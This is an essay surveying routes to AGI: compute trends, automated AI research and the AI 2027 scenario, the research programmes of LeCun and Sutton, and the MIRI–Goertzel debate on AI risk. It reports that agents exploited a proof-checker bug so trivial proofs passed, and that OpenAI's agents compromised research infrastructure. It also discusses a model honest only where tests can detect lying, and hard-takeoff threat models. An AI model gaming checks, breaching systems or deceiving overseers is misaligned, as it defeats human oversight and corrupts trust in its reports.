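Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three trends from the past decade. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, and investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together these give 3.75-fold annual growth, close to the fourfold growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, which brings the total to 11.25-fold, rounded down to 10. Another decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10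 billion, enough to run 10 billion copies of today's AI for every one running now.

Efficiency is probably the least certain of the three rates. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training a network to a fixed standard of image recognition took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. That means efficiency doubled every 16 months, which is growth by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Genewein and colleagues cite this work as part of their support for a factor of 3 a year, but using 1.7 instead would reduce overall growth from a factor of 11 a year to about 6.

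A more recent estimate is much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of six each year. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in size. They credited the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. The separate estimates from the three families were 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

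| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| The three rates above | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 | 2.9 years |
| Efficiency grows 6 times a year | 1.5 × 2.5 × 6 = 22.5 | 2.2 years |
| Investment stops growing | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 4.6 years |
| Both | 1.5 × 6 = 9 | 3.1 years |

Raising the efficiency rate from 3 to 6 would almost make up for losing all growth in investment. Both rates are well within the range that Ho and colleagues could not rule out, so better measurements of efficiency might be as useful as the companies' spending plans for estimating the speed of this route.

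AI could become much cheaper to run even if investment stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues use a rate at which the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of "at least" 4 each year. At a factor of 4, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen faster than this since 2023. The present abilities of the best models would therefore become very cheap even if the models stopped improving.

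It is riskier to assume that training would keep getting more efficient at the same rate if companies stopped building larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the largest gains depend on scale. Efficiency has improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers at the frontier, but by far less for developers of small models. Some innovations also look modest in small experiments, so researchers might need large ones to discover their value. If that is right, the 2.5 and the 3 in the multiplication are not independent, and a freeze on investment would reduce both. Training would then grow more slowly than 4.5 times a year.

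Intelligence also doesn't rise in proportion to effective compute. In Ho and colleagues' data, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount of capability, so exponential growth in compute produces steady progress. On their scale, the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed.

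Steady progress on this scale can still be fast in practice, since the same pace corresponds to a doubling every four or five months in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. But the pace can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what score AGI would need, or whether a single score could capture it. The companies are counting on AI to speed up the research so that progress is faster than the trend.

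### Handing the research to the models

Better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI from the same chips. This loop is known as recursive self-improvement, and it can happen without a program rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues also include AI that produces better training data and groups of AI agents that divide up work and specialise. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, shows how AI can improve by producing its own training data. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network first suggested, then trained the network to suggest those moves straight away, which made the next search stronger.

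Using AI to improve AI research does not necessarily cause runaway progress, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures. For progress to run away, each new model has to improve research enough to outweigh that difficulty. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated that this feedback was growing but still too weak for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

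OpenAI has set dates for automating its research. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that an October 2025 livestream gave the goals as an assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information noted that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had given March 2028 as the target for the researcher.

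OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system would also be able to set its own research questions.

OpenAI set the intern goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met. The definition also leaves room for frequent failure. That November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were completing only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Still, reaching even a loosely defined milestone on schedule is some evidence that the company can plan this kind of progress.

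The next step, choosing research directions, may be harder to measure. A test can show within minutes whether code runs, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction is good. In September, OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

### The chain of events in *AI 2027*

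*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is the best-known account of how automated research could lead to superintelligence. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on making AI good at AI research to stay ahead of its American and Chinese rivals.

In the scenario, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster in early 2026. This "progress multiplier" of 1.5 accounts for time spent waiting for experiments as well as thinking and coding. Agent-1 then helps to build Agent-2, which triples the pace in January 2027. OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks, and keeps training Agent-2 on games, coding problems and research tasks, adding new data each day that the previous day's version generated.

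Even a modest-looking multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress matters a lot to people who expect a sudden acceleration, because the gains compound. If algorithms normally become 3 times more efficient in a year, tripling the pace fits three years of gains into one, making them 27 times more efficient (3 × 3 × 3). With the same growth in hardware and investment, effective compute would grow about 100-fold in a year instead of 11-fold.

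In *AI 2027*, a set of study notes from Knowt, coding stops being the main constraint before research is fully automated. By March 2027, a company called OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman coder, but progress is only four times as fast because experiments still need compute. By the middle of the year, progress is ten times as fast. OpenBrain then creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027.

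The authors don't expect a high multiplier to last forever. In their example, a training cost that halves each year would halve every 3.65 days with a multiplier of 100, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran out of easy improvements or reached physical limits. The crucial assumptions are therefore how much improvement remains and how quickly AI can find it.

### How its authors revised their dates

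*AI 2027* presents 2027 as the single most likely year for superintelligence. People often mistake it for the date by which superintelligence was more likely than not, but the authors' medians were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written for the launch, Scott Alexander explained that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and suggested thinking of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

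The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, a milestone called the "Automated Coder". Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was that AI agents had improved at coding faster than either had expected.

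By August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had again moved its forecasts slightly earlier. It judged that the real world was moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. However, the group saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026.

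Its preferred forecasting method is a simple extrapolation of how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at the leading companies work twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times. He assumed that the extra speed, meaning the multiple minus one, doubles every five months. It would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

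The answer depends heavily on those inputs. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives about 33 months, which ends in 2029. If the extra speed doubled every ten months instead of five, even Kokotajlo's starting point would give a date in early 2030.

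The group also made forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, but he chose his own parameters for each method, and the group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already thought. Lifland still expects a later date than the model gives, partly because the model might have unknown faults and partly because good data could run short.

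These forecasts now explicitly assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. That makes them closer to estimates of how fast AI could develop than to predictions of how fast it will, so their dates aren't directly comparable with the Forecasting Research Institute's.

### What could slow it down

Supporters of this route acknowledge that it faces obstacles. Training needs ever more chips, memory and electricity, and the money to pay for them. It also needs data, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text could run out later this decade. Simply training models on their own output can make them worse. Reinforcement learning offers a way round this if people or AI systems can keep inventing useful tasks with reliable scores. Such tasks are much easier to invent for mathematics and programming than for managing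 a company or choosing a research project.

Even a score that looks reliable can be wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Proofs should be among the easiest kinds of work to check, so faulty scores are likely to be a bigger problem elsewhere. If training rewards a trick like this one, a company could get a model that has learned to fool the test without improving at the work.

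The growing difficulty of research is another possible obstacle. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers without having to train new people. They estimate that, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, reaching that number would take a little over a year at the same cost, though they acknowledge that the tenfold rate includes extra spending. At the fourfold rate without investment growth, it would still take only about two years. But more researchers would help much less if they had to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

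Genewein and colleagues also report a fairly broad consensus that today's training recipe isn't enough for human-level AGI. Models need better memory and continual learning, which means retaining what they learn from experience after training. Genewein and colleagues expect some of these abilities to come from additions to the current approach, which thousands of people are already working on, but they don't rule out needing something quite different. Supporters of the scaling route are therefore betting that well-funded researchers, with increasing help from AI, can find the new ideas it still needs along the way.

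### How the result is supposed to be beneficial

OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI in stages, so that developers and the public can learn from each system before a more powerful one arrives. This argument resembles Goertzel and Pitt's hope that ethics and engineering could advance together. Real users find faults that testers miss, and developers can correct them in the next version.

The approach works best when failures are visible and small enough to recover from. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened security and monitoring. The company learned from the failure only after the agents had got in, and faster research would leave less time to apply such lessons. If AI compressed a year of progress into a month, a safety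 fix that took three months to develop would arrive after three years' worth of progress.

The proposed answer is to speed up safety research too. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, and gives this as one reason for building it. Such a system could run many more experiments than people can and help monitor other AI systems. However, developers need to trust the system before they can rely on its work. They could begin with a model weak enough for people to check, but this works only if good alignment research is easier to recognise than to produce. Coding tests are easy to score, whereas a convincing argument that a model is safe might contain a mistake that nobody notices, so automation could speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

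In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain trains its model Agent-1 to follow a written list of goals and principles, but has no way to check whether the model has really adopted them. Agent-1 might be firmly committed to honesty, or it might be honest only about things the tests can detect. *AI 2027* has one ending in which the race continues and another in which people slow it down, and it says that the scenario is not a recommendation. A reader can accept its account of how automated research speeds up AI and still think that automating the research would be a terrible idea.

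OpenAI had already tried to organise its safety work around automation. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by the time of the announcement.

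In December 2023, the team produced useful research on whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 often did far better than its supervisor, though worse than when it was trained on correct answers. This suggested that a strong model can sometimes work out what a weaker supervisor means despite the supervisor's mistakes. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the strong model were trying to deceive its supervisor.

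Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and the company disbanded the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike said that his team had struggled to get enough compute and that safety had come second to new products. The episode shows that a company can promise resources for safety and then fail to protect them when other projects need the same chips. It leaves open whether automated alignment research can work, because the team never finished building the automated researcher it had planned.

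The original four-year deadline for solving the problem is July 2027. In September 2026, ten months before that deadline, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach fully automated, aligned self-improvement safely. It aims to build an automated researcher, which might help, by March 2028, eight months after the deadline.

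## The view that new scientific ideas must come first

The scaling route depends on researchers finding missing ideas along the way. Some prominent AI scientists, including Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, think those ideas are the real obstacle to AGI. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Sutton shared the 2024 award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Both think today's language models lack essential parts of intelligence. Neither thinks AGI is impossible or necessarily far off, and each has published a plan for getting closer to it.

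The case for this view starts from the fact that compute helps only as much as the method allows. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails at almost everything beyond toy problems, including chess. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so searching every line one move deeper takes about 35 times as much compute, and seeing one more move by each player takes over 1,000 times as much. Chess programs became strong because people found ways to ignore most lines and to judge a position without playing it out. If general intelligence depends on an idea like that, extra compute will achieve little until somebody has it, and trends in spending or chips don't show when that will happen.

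Money can pay for more attempts to find new ideas, but nobody knows how many it will take. Investors are already funding some. Fortune (2026) reported that Jerry Tworek left OpenAI and David Silver left Google DeepMind to start companies that would pursue new ways for AI to learn. Both gave up access to far more computing power than a new company can afford, which suggests they believe the big companies are on the wrong path, though founders also have a reason to tell investors so.

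### What present models lack

People usually keep getting better at a new job for months or years. This is continual learning, and today's models have little of it. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release. The model can use notes and earlier conversations, but it doesn't build new skills from them as it did in training. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and business partner, compares this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

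If developers keep training a released model by updating the whole network after each new example, they damage what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed explains that the coding tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and making one large update. That works for things many people want, but it doesn't let one user teach their own copy something specific.

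Better training may solve some of the problem. Most tests of AI agents reset the environment after every task, but real workplaces don't reset. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found that agents were less reliable when the session never reset. Reinforcement learning on sequences of tasks made them more reliable.

Long working memory, a separate ingredient, would let a system keep track of a project that lasts for months. A standard language model compares each piece of text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. Developers can add a store for the model to search, and newer designs such as Mamba need computation that grows only in proportion to length. But a system that can look up last month's mistake may still repeat it if it doesn't check, whereas learning from the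 mistake would change how the system works without a lookup.

A world model predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if an AI system took a particular action, so the system can try out plans without carrying them out. Sutton says AI can plan in Go and mathematics because people supply the rules, but that he knows of no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. He half expected a counterexample, and DeepMind's MuZero is one, since it learned to plan in Go and chess without being told the rules. Javed makes the narrower and more convincing claim that no system learns a model and plans with it using abstractions it has discovered for itself. People use such abstractions when they plan a trip, thinking about getting to the airport but not about nearly all the movements involved.

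Current models have some knowledge of how the world behaves, but it is patchy. Andrew Dai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Bloomberg that leading models understand images about as well as a three-year-old (*Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup*, 2026). He was launching a company to fix this, so the comparison is partly a sales pitch.

Models also need to make robust decisions in unfamiliar settings. They struggle with this partly because they learn so much from records of other people's actions. Suppose a model has read case notes in which doctors prescribed a drug after seeing a scan that the notes don't mention. In those notes, the prescription is good evidence that the patient has the disease it treats. If the model then prescribes the drug, it may treat its own choice as evidence of the disease and continue on that basis. More case notes of the same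 kind won't fix this, but letting the model act and see the results could. Models also have trouble distinguishing what is random from what they don't know, so they can't easily tell when it is worth finding out more.

The last ingredient is learning from few examples. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Fletcher and Khan (2026) explain in *Pathways to AGI* that he objects to ordinary tests because developers can achieve a high score with enough data or narrow practice. A model can learn a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but usually after training on an enormous amount of related text. This dependence matters most where little related text exists, as with a new disease or a company's unwritten practices.

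The list could be much longer. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) draws 23 constraints from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that none of them reduces to another, so neither scaling alone nor any single new architecture can produce AGI. That doesn't quite follow, because language models learned translation, summarising and programming, which are distinct skills, through much the same training. Bakshi accepts that some of the constraints may be less fundamental than they look.

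### Additions and replacements

Whether these gaps make AGI impossible to schedule depends on what it takes to fill them. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the present paradigm from paradigm shifts. Evolutions add something to today's large pretrained networks, such as a longer memory or another stage of training, while paradigm shifts replace something basic, such as the architecture or the way the system learns. Possible examples of paradigm shifts are reinforcement learning from the start and explicit world models. Many researchers with access to the largest models are already working on evolutions and can see whether each attempt helps. Paradigm shifts are likely to come when evolutions stop working, and Genewein and colleagues think they are almost impossible to predict.

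Continual learning might take only an evolution of current methods, if better memory and regular retraining are enough, or it might take a new approach. Javed thinks companies would have to train a new model from scratch to use his methods, because a model has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He also expects any new approach to perform worse at first, which a company with a product to sell would find hard to accept.

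The argument that AGI needs a paradigm shift is a stronger reason to be very uncertain about when AGI will arrive than to expect it late, because nobody can schedule a new idea and it might come next year. The argument is also compatible with a roadmap that sets no dates.

### LeCun's world-model architecture

LeCun wants machines to learn most of what they know by watching. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than a self-driving system needs. He thinks this is because the teenager already knows how objects move and what happens when they collide. In his lecture slides, LeCun (2022) estimated that a reward gives a few bits of information once in a while, a human label gives 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting the next frames of a video gives millions.

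In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a system with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module calculates how bad each predicted state would be, and an actor searches for actions that keep the total cost low. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

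Suppose a robot with this design has to fill a kettle. The actor proposes a series of movements, the world model predicts that the kettle will overflow, and the cost goes up. Because every module is differentiable, the system can calculate how a small change to each movement would change the predicted cost, and improve the plan step by step before it touches the tap. LeCun thus proposes planning with the same mathematics that trains neural networks.

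The hard part is learning the world model. Predicting a video pixel by pixel uses computation on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns the present and the future into compact summaries and predicts the future's summary from the present's. The system could make this prediction trivial by giving everything the same summary, so training also has to keep the summaries informative. A hierarchical version would stack several of these predictors, with the lower ones predicting the next moments in detail and the higher ones predicting further ahead in broader terms.

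*[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022) lists three main problems that its proposal has to solve. Machines have to learn to represent, predict and act mostly by observation. They have to reason in ways that work with gradient-based learning. They also have to represent what they perceive and what they plan at several levels of detail. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into smaller goals, which is a large part of a manager's or scientist's work.

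Researchers have made the most progress on the first of these problems. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, picking up objects and putting them down by planning towards a picture of the goal. This is good evidence that learning from video can prepare a system to act, but the tasks were short and simple. LeCun has since left Meta to make a $1 billion bet on world models, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. The money can pay for larger models and harder tasks, but the hierarchy and the configurator still need new ideas.

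### The Alberta Plan

Sutton criticizes scaling even though its supporters often quote his 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods able to use more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He thinks language models support this argument because they turned huge amounts of compute into ability, but also contradict it because they learned from human writing, which is finite. He calls them an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

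*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out 12 steps and a horizon of five to ten years, ending between 2027 and 2032. The plan is to build an agent that learns from its own stream of observations, actions and rewards. The agent would learn at every moment of its life, with no separate training period, and would also do some planning. One reason for learning continually is what Sutton and Javed now call the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other agents, so it is far more complex than any one of them, and no agent can learn everything it needs in advance.

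| Step | What researchers have to build |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learners that never stop adjusting, first with a fixed set of inputs and then inventing useful new ones |
| 3–6 | The same abilities for predicting events and choosing actions in tasks that never end |
| 7 | Planning that aims for the best average reward over time |
| 8 | A first complete agent, which plans one small step at a time |
| 9 | Ways to decide which possibilities to think about first |
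| 10 | A second agent, which plans with larger units of behaviour |
| 11 | The Oak architecture, which keeps replacing parts that aren't useful |
| 12 | An agent that makes a person or another agent more capable |

The first step is deliberately simple. The learner multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. After each example, it changes every weight by

step size × error × input.

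Standard methods use the same step size for every weight. Suppose one input is informative and the other is noise, both equal 1, and the prediction is too low by 1. With a shared step size of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.1, so the learner gives the noise as much credit as the informative input. If the noise input has its own step size of 0.001, its weight rises by only 0.001. The learner has to discover these step sizes itself.

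Sutton thinks the same technique could prevent most catastrophic forgetting, because weights that hold settled knowledge would have tiny step sizes. The second step also needs new features. Continual backpropagation, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, provides them by adding units with random weights while the network learns, whereas ordinary training randomizes weights only at the start.

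The tenth step is meant to give the agent its own abstractions. Suppose a household robot has learned to detect a feature of its surroundings, such as whether a cupboard is open. It sets itself the task of opening the cupboard, learns how to do it, and learns what usually follows. It can then treat "open the cupboard" as a single step when it plans breakfast. In the Oak architecture, if that step never helps with any plan, the robot eventually drops it and tries building one from another feature. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises the later version, in which the agent also constructs the features as part of this cycle.

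Unlike the 2012 AGI roadmap, the Alberta Plan puts its steps in order and explains why the later ones need the earlier ones. Sutton and colleagues still call all research plans "suspect and provisional". They think a complete system can't be built without the right parts, and that nobody can be sure which parts are right until a complete system exists. They therefore work on the parts and the complete system at once, and expect to waste some effort.

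Progress has been slow by the plan's timetable. DeepMind closed the Alberta office that Sutton co-founded, and Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that he was planning a non-profit to carry on the work. In July 2026 he and Javed launched a company, Oak Lab. Its first research post described NetworkIDBD, a version of the step-size method for neural networks. It found the real pattern in noisy data, while the standard method also learned the noise. This is useful progress on the first two of the plan's 12 steps. Sutton considers the second step almost the most important, and in 2026 he still hoped to get it working well "in the next couple years".

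Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with today's memory chips but might be possible in five to ten years. Sutton argues that computing doubles in efficiency every 18 months, which makes it about 100 times more efficient in ten years. An agent that needed 2,000 watts today would then need 20. In five years the gain would be about tenfold, so the agent would have to run on 200 watts today to reach the target by then. Neither calculation includes the time needed to discover the algorithm.

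The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* reports that researchers have proposed many alternatives to backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's weights, but none has displaced it in practice. This history counts less against Oak Lab than against a complete replacement, because continual backpropagation keeps the standard method and adds to it. But Oak Lab's methods still have to work in a network large enough to compete with a language model.

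Javed plans to hire slowly, because new colleagues have to understand the problem as he and Sutton do before they can help. More money would therefore not speed up this programme much, at least at first. LeCun and Sutton both think AGI needs new ideas, but they disagree about what should come first, so a funder can't get an agreed answer from them about which ideas to support. LeCun wants to begin with huge amounts of recorded video, while Sutton wants to avoid prepared training sets.

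### What the results of 2026 tested

Mathematics has produced the strongest evidence against this view. In June 2026, Sutton argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. By the end of the year, AI had proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. It had also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a previously open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be. These are real discoveries, so Sutton's claim as stated no longer holds, at least in mathematics.

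His explanation still holds in part. A computer can check a formal proof, so a system can learn which attempts worked without judging them itself. The rules of mathematics are also known in advance. Mathematics therefore doesn't test whether AI can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world, or tell a good idea from a bad one when no checker exists.

It also leaves unresolved what Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and Lerchner doubts that the models can form fundamentally new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could derive general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

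This is an intuition, not an experimental result, and the comparison is a bit unfair because no individual scientist made that progress alone either. It took generations of people, with new instruments and measurements. A fairer test would let many copies of the model run experiments and build on one another's results.

Theoretical physics could provide such a test, but only if the problem required new concepts. A hard calculation within an accepted theory is similar to mathematics, because physicists have already supplied the concepts. An AI system would have to find a new quantity or principle in the data and use it to make predictions that experiments then confirmed. The experiments might take years to confirm even a successful theory, however fast the system could think.

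Interactive puzzles test something closer to what LeCun and Sutton care about. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning. That result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI can't learn how an unfamiliar world works and then act on what it has learned. Better memory also extends the existing paradigm, and it required no new theory of intelligence.

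But playing the games didn't change Astra's weights, so the result doesn't show that a model can keep improving through months of work in a changing organisation. Froger and colleagues' finding about sessions that never reset suggests that longer use creates other problems. The games also didn't require Astra to learn physical skills or build lasting abstractions from camera images.

So far, AI systems have overcome predicted limits fastest where rules are stable and success is easy to score. People who expect other limits to last could help by saying in advance what would change their minds. Bakshi does this with five predictions, each tied to a family of benchmarks and a result that would refute it.

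### Whether adoption sets the pace

Some people think the missing ideas would change the world only gradually once they arrived. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology". They put electricity in the same category, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They say that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products all take time. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals and courts have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there can do serious harm.

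This is a strong argument about when AI will transform the economy but a weaker one about when AGI will exist. Sarma and colleagues treat the two as separate stages.

People who expect faster change reply that AI companies can automate their own research first. These companies don't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt anything, and they already have the computers, the staff and a strong motive. Genewein and colleagues think it is a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference. Even systems that fall short of AGI might help find the next paradigm.

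Automated research would be easiest for ideas that can be tested with little compute. The first steps of the Alberta Plan use very simple learners, so automated researchers could try huge numbers of step-size methods. Testing whether the best ones work in a frontier model would still require a large training run. And if today's models do have trouble forming new concepts, running more copies might produce many variations on familiar ideas but not the new idea that is needed.

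## The view that AGI should not be built until it can be made safe

Goertzel, the scaling companies, LeCun and Sutton are all trying to build AGI, though they disagree about how. Another group thinks nobody should build it until researchers know how to make it safe. The best-known arguments for this view come from the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, whose founding Eliezer Yudkowsky led in 2000. People there commonly believed that anyone who built advanced AGI without first learning how to make it safe would probably end the human race.

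Goertzel had worked with the institute. It helped fund the start of OpenCog in 2008, and he held the title of director of research there for a while. By 2010 some of the institute's supporters were commenting on his blog posts that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody. He answered in October with an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. In it he gave the name "Scary Idea" to their belief that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to humanity. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe people out in the worst case, but he objected to the claim that this was highly likely.

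### The argument and the first premise

Goertzel could find no clear statement of the argument, so he put one together from conversations and online posts. In his version, an AGI that can improve its own design might become vastly more intelligent very quickly, in a "hard takeoff" that people would have little hope of stopping. What happened to the world would then depend on the AGI's goals, and very few of the goals a mind could have leave any room for human beings. Developers can't simply program in the right goals, because human values are complicated and a nearly correct version might still lead to something terrible. So if developers succeed in building an AGI without a sound theory of its goals, the result will probably be fatal to humanity.

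He thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. On the first premise, he considered a hard takeoff possible but didn't know how to estimate its probability. He thought it was very unlikely before a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. In that case, researchers would have time to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. People would then know much more when deciding what to do next, and they might choose to pause.

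So far, progress has been gradual enough to fit Goertzel's view. AI does a growing share of AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own. However, gradual progress helps only if people act on the warnings, and the current version of the premise doesn't require a takeoff in days. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worry about AI that automates AI research and becomes far superhuman within months or a few years. Goertzel's own view is close to this. In *Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) expected well under 16 years between human-level AGI and a Singularity.

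### Whether most goals are bad for people

The institute usually argued for the second premise by saying that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Such a mind could harm people without hating them, just as builders harm the ants on a construction site without hating the ants.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) is a written debate on the matter between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. They discuss a class that Goertzel had helped to teach at Rutgers University, where Anna Salamon of the institute had presented the argument about random minds. Goertzel had replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He would give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it in a caring way and integrate it into society. By his account,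 Salamon then fell back on saying that the risk was still above zero and the stakes were high.

Goertzel's reply succeeds against that argument, which Muehlhauser didn't try to defend. The minds that matter are the ones that developers' methods are likely to produce. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are not random minds. But nobody writes their goals in by hand, which is what Goertzel meant to do with OpenCog. Scher and colleagues explain that an automated process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and that nobody can adjust those numbers manually to give the model a particular goal. The premise therefore doesn't require a random draw, only that developers can't reliably control or check which goals their training produces.

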